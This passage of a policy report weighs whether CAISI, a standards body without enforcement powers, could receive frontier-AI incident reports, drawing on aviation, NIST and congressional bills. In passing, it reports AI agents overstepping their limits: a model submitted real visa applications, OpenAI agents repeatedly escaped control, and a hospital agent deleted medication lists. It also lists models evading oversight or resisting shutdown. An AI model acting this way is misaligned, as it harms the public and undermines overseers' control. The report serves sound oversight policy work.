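The agencies at the other end also have problems. In September, CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Its acting director was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff after the previous year's cuts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, says CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release in 2026. A CISA official might therefore have to judge the theft of a model without having used one like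 it. CAISI could help a good deal by explaining the model, if someone connected the two offices in time.

### Following up and publishing the lessons

On Monday the developer discovers that the intruder had also entered its network the previous Wednesday and copied the other 1.4 terabytes. The intruder now has the complete model, not just the third that appeared to be missing on Friday. The FBI and the NSA need to know at once, and so does anyone who decided on Friday that the response could wait because the intruder had only part of the weights.

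First reports are often wrong in this way. Wei and Heim suggest that phased reporting may suit serious AI incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and a fuller account once the developer has investigated. The receiver would need a case officer to request the second account and compare it with the first, and the legal power to demand it if the developer stopped replying. CAISI could rely only on good relations with the developer, and those may not be enough to find out why nobody noticed the intruder on Wednesday.

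A few weeks later, other developers should be able to read how the intruder got in and which signs to look for in their own logs. They might also learn that a limit on how much data one account can send out would have stopped the copying early. The receiver should wait to share these details until companies have fixed the flaw, because Wei and Heim point out that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks. Removing the developer's name would help less than usual, because there are so few frontier developers that their employees could probably guess which one it was.

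Standards bodies routinely turn cases into guidance, and the practices that CAISI issued with the NSA and CISA in October show that it can do this for incidents. It is less certain what CAISI may publish. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about a *Wall Street Journal* report that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He called CAISI's experts "a trusted resource" for developers and asked the White House to let them publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press still reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

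The halt seems to have been partial. NIST's page includes CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's story. On 24 November the center also published its draft on measuring uplift. So it can apparently still publish methods, and at least for a while it could publish findings about a Chinese model. The lessons of the Friday theft would concern an American developer's failure, which is probably the hardest kind of finding for CAISI to release.

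### Seven choices that the law leaves open

In a study completed at the RAND research institute, Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They identified seven design choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make. The table applies their list to incidents at frontier developers.

| Dimension | Options | Federal position in late 2026 |
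|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety; accountability for harm | Guidance leans towards learning, but no law sets a goal |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Guidance asks developers to submit; no law names a receiver |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | October guidance covers agents that exceed their limits; a cyber reporting rule not yet in force would cover many thefts |
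| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Guidance describes near misses as well as incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | No general rule for AI reports |
| Action after a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | No agency has a set procedure |

In the fourth row, a hazard is a flaw in a system, such as an account that can download a whole model without a second person's approval. It becomes a situation once the system is exposed to the outside world, for instance when that account can be used over the internet. It is a near miss if an intruder gets in and starts copying the model, but an engineer stops the copying in time. A completed theft that leads to an attack is a harm event.

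The agencies could make most of these seven choices in guidance, and they have already made some. They have described the incidents that matter most to them, included near misses, and asked developers to report. They have not settled who will receive the reports, what protection the receiver can promise, or what it must do once it has a report. CAISI can't settle these by writing a better guide, because it cannot give itself legal duties or limit what other agencies do with information.

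The choice of goal affects all the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will report less. Agencies that can't punish anyone usually run the systems that aim at learning, so that goal suits CAISI. But a developer may not think of CAISI as separate from the rest of the Commerce Department, or from the White House.

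Wei and Heim left security incidents, including thefts of weights, outside the main scope of their study and suggest that such incidents may need different procedures. Their list of choices still applies to the Friday theft, but their lessons from aviation and medicine fit accidents better than thefts. A foreign spy's break-in has to be handled by different people, and with a different degree of secrecy, than a pilot's honest mistake.

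### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The AP still gave that figure in November, after fiscal 2027 had begun, and compared it with the British institute's budget, which is about eight times as large. IFP puts the money available in fiscal 2026 nearer $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Agencies usually have to repay such loans within five years, as Egan and colleagues explain, so the loan does not really increase CAISI's budget.

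NIST does not appear to publish a current headcount for CAISI. Egan and colleagues estimate that a technical employee would cost $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, a $10 million budget would pay for about 29 people, with nothing left for computing or travel. The actual headcount could be higher if CAISI pays less or borrows staff from other agencies. At the estimated rate, ten people for a night desk would use about a third of the budget.

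Hiring them would also be difficult. The best-paid post in NIST's fiscal 2025 budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a similar job in late 2025. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said CAISI could use more resources and suggested recruiting talented people for "tours of duty". That could work well for evaluations but would be riskier for incident reports, because a developer may hesitate to describe its security failures to someone who will be working for a competitor in a year.

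Several people have proposed larger budgets:

| Proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| House bill H.R. 9363, as it stood in July 2026 | $20 million |
| "Limited" CAISI, estimated by IFP | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| CNAS proposal by Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million |
| "Equipped" CAISI, estimated by IFP | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | Close to $100 million |

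The president's request would nearly triple the budget but would not necessarily pay for work on incidents. IFP concluded that a center with $26 million could run basic evaluations but would still lack the capacity to bring AI incident response into industry standards or to protect developers' technology from theft. Both are directly relevant to the Friday call. The larger proposals were not designed around receiving reports either. Egan and colleagues' plan for 100 staff includes ten people for liaison and ten for operations and legal work, but no separate line item for receiving incident reports at all hours.

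Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, also proposed an amendment to raise its figure to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Deciding whether CAISI will receive incident reports would make its needs easier to estimate.

### Leadership and the White House

CAISI's last two directors were Collin Burns, who stayed four days, and Chris Fall, who stayed three months. NIST's director has filled in since July. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reported that the White House pushed Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. Fall's appointment was reportedly always meant to be temporary.

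The turnover would matter even if every director were excellent, because a developer whose model has been stolen wants to call someone it has dealt with before, and other agencies need to know who can speak for the center at any hour. The reason for Burns's removal matters too. Anthropic is one of the companies most likely to have an incident to report, and it has seen Burns lose the job of running the office that might receive that report because of a link to the company.

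The center has been moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The AP's account in November mentioned only an informal request to report to a White House office.

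Critics worry about the center's independence, while others hope the arrangement will bring it prominence and money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy.

Each side is right about different steps in handling incident reports. A receiver with direct access to the National Cyber Director could get the FBI and the NSA to act faster on a Friday night than an office several levels down in the Commerce Department. The same connection could discourage a developer from reporting an incident, especially one on bad terms with the administration, and make an embarrassing lesson harder to publish. The worry about independence has more evidence for now, because the reported restrictions on publishing and the removal of a director have already happened, while the money has so far only been requested.

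Congress could pass a law that keeps much of the benefit and reduces the risk. The law might let the receiver alert the White House about emergencies but have career staff handle the reports and decide what to publish.

### The Pentagon's new assignment

The White House began to address the reporting problem itself in October 2026, shortly after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed real visa applications during a test. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

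Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The case was harmless, but it shows that a receiver needs a wide range of contacts, since few people planning for AI incidents would have thought to include the visa office.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. No law appears to require this. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer.

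The task force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. This would address one of the developers' main fears. But urging agencies to be lenient is much weaker than a law that forbids them to use the reports, and it would not stop private lawsuits or action by state attorneys general.

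Michael's department has staff on duty at all hours and long experience handling secrets, the things CAISI most obviously lacks. It is a less natural place to report a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hospital agent that deletes medication lists. The department also doesn't have to run the process Michael designs. He could send the reports to CAISI, or have another agency take the calls and use CAISI for technical advice. The administration does not appear to have published the process yet.

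### What the Center for a New American Security proposed

Egan and colleagues had set out a fuller plan for responding to AI incidents a year earlier. They wanted the government to name CAISI as its lead office on AI risks, while other agencies kept their specialities. For incidents, CAISI would supply the technical knowledge and others would do much of the practical work.

CISA would update its playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that federal agencies follow in a cyber emergency, with help from CAISI and the AI companies. They would add a working definition of an AI incident that distinguishes attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that endanger infrastructure or national security. AI companies would also join the information-sharing center that the Action Plan proposed for infrastructure operators. Officials and companies would rehearse together in tabletop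 exercises, which are discussions of how to respond to an imaginary crisis. CISA held two such exercises on AI in 2024. The Friday theft would be a good scenario for a third, because it would quickly test whether participants know whom to call.

They proposed an AI Security Review Board to investigate incidents after they happen. It was modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and company experts that the government set up after a 2021 executive order. In 2024 that board published a severely critical report on how Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's cloud and read US government email. It completed only three major investigations, because its members worked part-time and it could not compel companies to provide evidence. The Trump administration had dismissed its members by early 2025, citing inefficiencies. The proposed AI board would have full-time members, the power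 to issue subpoenas and legal protection for companies that cooperated.

Those powers would fill the biggest gap in checking the facts, and the board would provide an outlet for the lessons even if CAISI could not publish them. The board would be much less useful on the Friday night itself, since the inquiry into Microsoft took just under a year.

The plan also assumes that the government will hear about incidents. Egan and colleagues wanted officials to prepare a reporting duty, to be imposed only if voluntary sharing proved inadequate. OpenAI's unreported near-misses in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in are good evidence that voluntary sharing is inadequate.

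### CAISI measured against each step

The table splits checking facts into two parts because CAISI's position on each is so different. "Partial" means CAISI has some of the skills or contacts but lacks the authority, the staff or the procedure.

| Step | CAISI's position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secure channel, staffed at all hours | Absent | Classified testing is possible, but the center's page gives no incident contact, and a two-person night desk would take about a third of its budget |
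| Triage | Partial | Evaluators may know what the affected model can do; the center has no published criteria and no power to call out other agencies |
| Verification: what the model can do | Present | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models or with reduced safeguards |
| Verification: how the incident happened | Partial | It has found security flaws in products and advised developers, but has no known forensic team and cannot demand logs |
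| Protected storage | Partial | Trade secret law and possibly its research agreements protect some information; it has no published rule against using a report to punish the company |
| Routing | Partial | The TRAINS Taskforce covers more than ten agencies, but its purpose is testing |
| Follow-up | Partial | It has good working relations with developers and no power to insist on an answer |
| Published lessons | Partial | It helped write the October guidance on incidents, but has faced reported limits on publishing its findings |

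## Can a body without enforcement powers run an incident reporting system?

A body without enforcement powers can run a reporting system, and some US agencies already do. NASA has collected safety reports from pilots for 50 years without being able to punish them. NIST keeps a national database of software flaws and can investigate building collapses. But these systems rely on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks, such as a separate regulator or a disaster too visible to hide.

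One could argue against CAISI as the receiver of AI incident reports in four steps:

1. Companies will not reliably report their worst incidents unless the law makes them.
2. A legal duty works only if someone can punish those who ignore it.
3. CAISI is a standards body and cannot punish anyone.
4. So CAISI cannot be the receiver.

The first step is true of only some incidents, the second is mostly right, and the third is plainly true. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the agency receiving the reports must be the one that punishes companies for not sending them.

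### Why NASA collects pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

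The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program in 1975 and asked NASA to handle the reports. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA did this because "its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from trusting the program. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power over pilots' licenses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

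Suppose a pilot taxis across a runway without permission, nobody is hurt, and the pilot files a report. A strip on the form holds the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one of them may call the pilot to clear up a detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original report.

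The strip is also the pilot's proof of having reported, which matters because a report brings limited immunity. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it hears about the runway from someone else, such as a controller, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if four conditions hold:

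- the pilot did not break the rule deliberately
- the event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

ASRS does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. Pilots and airlines must still make any other reports the law requires. So ASRS mainly collects mistakes, hazards and near-misses.

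NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the early days. It now usually gets more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. February 2026 was quieter, with 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for using the data, less than 20% of reports reach the public database.

When a report describes a continuing danger, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It sent 36 in February, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA cannot order a repair, but recipients often act on the alerts. In 2023, for example, after an alert about its taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could have trouble seeing in bad weather.

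ASRS is good evidence against the first step of the argument, at least for events that hurt nobody. Reporting bird strikes is also voluntary, yet Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Few people blame pilots for these collisions, and people will report a good deal voluntarily when it does them little harm.

ASRS still depends partly on enforcement by the FAA. Pilots trust NASA with their reports because it cannot punish them, but they file those reports partly to gain immunity from FAA penalties. CAISI could also receive reports without having the power to punish developers, but no federal agency licenses frontier developers or routinely fines them for losing control of an agent, so there is no obvious penalty to waive in exchange for reporting.

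### Why the aviation model may not transfer

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a system for reporting close calls, modeled on ASRS, and asked NASA to run it, but it has had little success. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, according to a 2022 count that Wei and Heim cite, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA was already trusted to run ASRS, so a neutral receiver was evidently not enough. One likely reason is that a railroad has to sign an agreement before its employees can take part, whereas any pilot can write to ASRS. CAISI's testing agreements work more like the railroads' arrangement.

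The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can keep a pilot who crossed a runway anonymous by removing the name and a few details from the report, because the pilot is one of many thousands. Removing those details would rarely hide the source of an AI incident report, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Destroying the original report would make things worse, because investigators might need the logs. A receiver would therefore have to rely on legal limits on how others could use the reports.

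The people who decide whether to report also have different interests in aviation and AI. A pilot who reports is protecting a license, and the airline may hardly be affected. At an AI developer, managers and lawyers would decide whether to report a failure, knowing that the details could help competitors or lead to a lawsuit. Wei and Heim point out that developers already share little about their models and training data, partly because they are competing. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs also depend on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

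Five working days is fast enough for a report of a badly painted taxiway, but in the hypothetical Friday-night theft of a model's weights, the intruder could have had the whole model by Saturday morning. NASA does pass on urgent information faster, after removing names, but its staff are there to learn from mistakes over months and years, not to stop an intruder.

A confidential channel for employees is the part most worth copying. An engineer at OpenAI who disagreed with the advice in June to let the hacking test continue would have had no designated federal office to write to in confidence. Frontier developers employ thousands of people, which would make an individual reporter harder to identify. Several engineers at different companies might each report a small escape that their managers considered trivial, and an analyst reading all the reports could notice the pattern, much as hearing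 about the first crew's near-miss could have given warning before Flight 514 crashed.

Employees would need stronger protection than pilots get, though. The FAA's promise covers fines and licenses, which pilots fear most from the government. An engineer at an AI company would be more afraid of losing their job, and NASA's methods do nothing to prevent that. Congress would have to forbid retaliation and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to silence people who report.

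### Compulsory and voluntary reports

The evidence on serious harm favors compulsory reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two systems that collected reports from New York hospitals. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system, run by the body that accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from hospitals there over a similar period.

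The ratio is more than 60 to one, but it probably exaggerates the effect of making reporting mandatory, because the voluntary system was meant for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and the state may have counted milder ones. Different definitions are still unlikely to explain the whole gap. Dixon and Frase also mention a federal database of voluntary reports in which only 103 providers were registered when the country had 6,129 hospitals. The agency that runs the database warns that it can't be used to calculate how common any type of incident is.

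Their figures on cars are harder to interpret. Between 2016 and 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After it made reporting compulsory in 2021, it recorded 522 crashes in less than two years. But the first figure is for investigations and the second is for reports, and more of these cars were on the road by then. Compulsory reporting surely helped the agency see more crashes, but it is unclear how many more.

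Dixon and Frase do not conclude that every report should be compulsory. A legal duty covers only the incidents that lawmakers thought of, and new technology tends to fail in other ways. They recommend a hybrid system with three channels:

- developers and other organizations must report certain serious incidents
- the same organizations can voluntarily report incidents outside that duty
- members of the public can report harm they have suffered or seen.

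A duty to report only actual harm would not cover the hospital agent's deletion of the medication lists. The developer could report it voluntarily, but might not know about it. A nurse could report it through the public channel. Mandatory, voluntary and public reports would be much more useful if they used the same categories, which is why Dixon and Frase want a single federal framework. Hospital reporting has no such framework. More than half the states adopted compulsory reporting based on the same national list of serious events, but many changed the list, so the results are hard to combine.

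The hybrid system fits what is known about OpenAI's incidents in 2026. The company quickly announced the Hugging Face break-in once it had made the connection, but California alleges that it did not disclose most of the other times it lost control of agents. Voluntary reporting seems to work best for incidents that are about to become public anyway, and less well for earlier ones that could have served as warnings.

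A duty to report needs someone to enforce it. Congress accepted this for cyber incidents when it let CISA subpoena a company that stays silent and refer it to the Justice Department. Some evidence suggests that it also matters who receives the reports. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Companies may have become more careful because the official reading their reports could sue them. A receiver that couldn't sue would probably get franker reports but do less to make companies careful.

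### NIST's vulnerability database

NIST has run the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for more than 20 years. The database lists flaws in software and hardware, such as a bug that lets an attacker log in without a password. Researchers and vendors submit the flaws to a separate public list, and NIST's system copies each new entry within about an hour. Analysts then add details, including how severe the flaw is and which product versions have it. Security teams use these details to decide which flaws to fix first. NIST counted about 300,000 users in the 30 days before 7 April 2026.

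NIST does not need enforcement powers to run the National Vulnerability Database, but its work on the database nearly stopped in February 2024, and it has never caught up. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the breakdown to an expired contract and a shortage of money. If NIST had been able to keep up, the database would be an excellent argument for putting a receiver for AI incident reports in a standards agency.

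The analysts are contractors, and almost all worked for one company. A larger firm had bought that company in 2021, which made it ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew about the problem by July 2022 but did not have a new contract in place until May 2024, three months after the old one lapsed. The new team was not fully trained until November. CISA, which had paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, or about half the database's budget, did not renew its support. The official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money because the laboratory had other priorities.

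NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but its analysts had never managed 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. Even when attackers were known to be using a flaw, the analysts took longer than one weekday to process it in about a third of the cases the inspectors checked.

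In April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped trying to add details to every flaw, partly because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now prioritizes flaws that could do the most widespread damage, and it moved the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". The analysts had also worked faster, adding details to nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist: "our ability to keep up is just not there".

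The inspectors expected more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). At its 2025 pace, NIST could fully process fewer than half of them. It had asked the public how to modernize the database, with comments due by 13 October.

A receiver of AI incident reports would get far fewer reports at first. Even if every frontier developer had lost control of agents 80 times, as California alleges OpenAI did, the reports would number in the hundreds. A channel for the public could bring in far more, especially if people used AI to write their complaints. NASA handles 10,000 reports a month partly because it decided long ago to analyze only some of them in detail. NIST tried to analyze everything and changed its policy after its backlog had been growing for two years. CAISI would be wise to decide which reports to prioritize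 before it accepts any.

Judging urgency would still be difficult. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had its own cybersecurity specialists rate 69 security flaws under the standard scoring system, with two people rating each flaw separately. The two ratings matched for only eight flaws. NIST replied that its analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks their scores, so they presumably do better. But the scoring system for security flaws is mature and has detailed written rules, and nothing comparable exists for deciding whether an escaped AI agent is an emergency.

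The inspectors also found that NIST and CISA had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. In May 2024, CISA started its own program to add details to records of the same flaws, using the same contractor, and the two agencies did not coordinate. Something similar could easily happen if CISA received cyber reports about AI and CAISI received the rest, since a stolen model or a hijacked agent belongs in both groups.

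NIST had no strategic plan for the database, and no law specified how it should be run or what results it had to produce, so managers could let it compete with the laboratory's other work. Better management would have helped, but so would a statute with deadlines and a dedicated budget. The database failed for reasons unrelated to enforcement, and most of them could also affect CAISI, which has a small budget and no statute.

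### NIST as an investigator

NIST has stronger powers to investigate building failures. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act, its director can send a team to investigate a failure that killed many people or could have done so. The team should be in place within 48 hours if practicable. Its members can enter the site, inspect records and take away pieces of the building. The director can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents on the team's behalf. NIST can't enforce a subpoena itself, but if someone refuses to comply, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it.

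Congress also barred the use of any part of a team's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the matters it covers. NIST must withhold information if its director finds that publishing it might endanger the public. It must also withhold safety information that people volunteer if the information is not directly related to the failure and publishing it would discourage others from coming forward.

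A fire at the Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, led to one of the first investigations under the act. On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks ignited foam on the walls around the stage, and 100 people died. NIST's investigators built a copy of part of the club in a laboratory and burned it with and without sprinklers. Conditions became deadly within about 90 seconds without sprinklers, but people in that part of the club could have survived with them.

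In June 2005 the team recommended sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones that hold more than 100 people. NIST could not require clubs to install them, because states and cities adopt the building codes. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes model codes, had already tightened its rules in 2003. The use of NIST's report in court was limited, but survivors and families relied on other evidence and eventually received settlements of about $176 million.

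A similar law for AI could let CAISI subpoena a developer's logs after a serious incident without making it a regulator. The limits on use would suit AI well, because they protect the investigators' report but still let injured people prove the same facts by other means. Covering failures that could have killed many people is also useful, since it would let investigators examine near-misses.

This precedent does not include a duty to report, however. Congress did not need to require building owners to call NIST, because a collapse is on the news within minutes. An AI developer can keep a theft of model weights secret for months. The nightclub investigation also took more than two years, which is reasonable for changing a building code but too slow for containing an intruder. CAISI would need both investigative powers and a requirement that developers report incidents to it, and somebody would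 still have to handle the emergency.

### Separating the three powers

"Enforcement" can refer to the power to compel a developer to report a theft to the government, the power to investigate the theft by demanding logs and questioning staff, or the power to order a remedy, such as suspending a test or withdrawing a model. American law already divides these powers in several fields.

| Event | Duty to report, and to whom | Who investigates | Who can order a remedy |
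|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accident | Yes, to the National Transportation Safety Board | The board | FAA |
| Pilot's mistake without an accident | Usually none; NASA takes voluntary reports | NASA studies patterns; the FAA may investigate a violation | FAA |
| Large spill of a hazardous substance | Yes, to the Coast Guard's National Response Center | Environmental Protection Agency or Coast Guard | Environmental Protection Agency or Coast Guard |
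| Building collapse | None to NIST | NIST, with subpoenas | State and local authorities |
| Crash of an automated car | Yes, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The same agency, and sometimes the safety board | The same agency |
| Loss of control of a frontier AI agent | No general federal duty | No dedicated agency; the FBI if there may be a crime | No agency with a clear general power |

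The power to compel a report is fairly easy to separate from the job of receiving it. Congress can require companies to report, and a separate agency can pursue those that don't. When a factory spills a large amount of a dangerous chemical, its operators must tell the National Response Center at once, and the Environmental Protection Agency can seek penalties if they don't. Under California's AI law, developers similarly report to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

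The argument against CAISI therefore wrongly assumes that a body needs enforcement powers to receive compulsory reports. However, Wei and Heim found that regulators usually oversee mandatory reporting and that other agencies mostly handle voluntary reports. CAISI would also have to tell the enforcing agency when a developer fails to report, which could strain the relationship with developers that makes it useful. The law could reduce this strain by making failure to report the offense and protecting companies that report on time.

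Either a regulator or a body without enforcement powers can investigate incidents. The safety board and NIST both show that investigators can demand evidence without being able to order a remedy. Keeping investigators separate from a regulator may even make them more candid, because Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Similarly, if CAISI had tested the hospital's model before release and found nothing wrong, it might be slow to conclude that its own test had been inadequate. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, and want developers to build systems that record what happened, as a flight recorder does. An outside investigator would be preferable if CAISI had approved of the model's performance, though CAISI's evaluators could still help reproduce the failure.

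CAISI should be most reluctant to accept the power to order a remedy. If it could withdraw a developer's best model from the market, the developer's lawyers would treat every call to it as a call to a regulator. But leaving that power with another agency slows the response, because whoever receives the report has to explain it to that agency, which has to trust the explanation enough to act. In aviation, NASA can remove the names from an urgent warning before giving it to the FAA. There are so few AI developers that, even without names, the agency giving the order would nearly always know whose report it was reading, so the protection would have to come from limits on how the report can be used, like those in some bills in Congress.

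When OpenAI decided to restart its hacking tests in July, a receiver at CAISI could only have asked the company to wait. If OpenAI had refused, CAISI would have needed to call an agency that could order a pause, and it is not clear that any federal agency had that authority.

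## Which agency would the proposals in Congress make the receiver?

Most of the proposals in Congress would make the Department of Commerce the receiver, but they name different offices within it. One bill would have developers report AI incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, another to a new Under Secretary, and a third would let them report voluntarily to NIST. Only an early draft of the second bill named CAISI as the receiver, and its sponsors dropped that provision within two months. No proposal appears to have passed either chamber. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

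| Proposal | Who would receive reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | $2 million per day | Sent to a House committee on 25 June; no sign of a vote |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per day | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
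| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per day | Sent to two House committees on 23 July; no sign of a vote |
| Secure AI Development Act | NIST, working with CISA | None (voluntary) | None for not reporting | Announced in the Senate on 21 July; no sign of a vote |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Not named in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Civil penalties, amount not given | Outline published on 19 November |

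### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that deals with almost nothing else. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers are risky enough for the law to cover. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

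- a model acted as if it was trying to escape oversight, deceive people, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have
- someone stole model weights, or tried to with a credible chance of success
- a model turned out to be capable of giving serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research in a way that might endanger the public or national security
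- one of the above nearly happened and would have been seriously dangerous, but something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it.

The Secretary could add to the list by regulation. Any incident on the list counts even if nobody is hurt, so the bill is much broader than California's law.

The last item is the near-miss clause. It would cover an agent that tries to break into a water company's controls and fails only because the company's server happens to be offline. It would not apply if the developer's monitoring stopped the agent a second before it got in, although the attempt itself might still be reportable under the first item. Moran presumably didn't want to burden developers whose safeguards work, but other developers could learn a good deal from a safeguard that only just worked in time.

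A first report could be incomplete, but the developer would have to update it after learning more. The Secretary would set a shorter deadline for incidents that posed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. After receiving a report of such an incident, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

Moran's bill would also protect developers more than any of the others. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate or punish that developer. The report would be exempt from public records laws. The same limits would apply if the Secretary passed it to the FBI or an intelligence agency. People harmed in the incident could still sue, but would have to prove their case with evidence from other sources.

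One broad exception, however, would still let officials use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. An official who wanted to take a model offline could probably use that exception to justify the decision. After the June order against Anthropic, developers might not find the protection very reassuring.

The bill does not name an office within Commerce or provide any money. The Secretary could assign the reports to CAISI, the export control bureau or a single aide. Moran's bill would also let the Secretary work with other agencies to receive and act on reports, so CISA could take them in. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a page from a legislation-tracking service, lists no sponsor besides Moran and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

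### From CAISI to an Under Secretary

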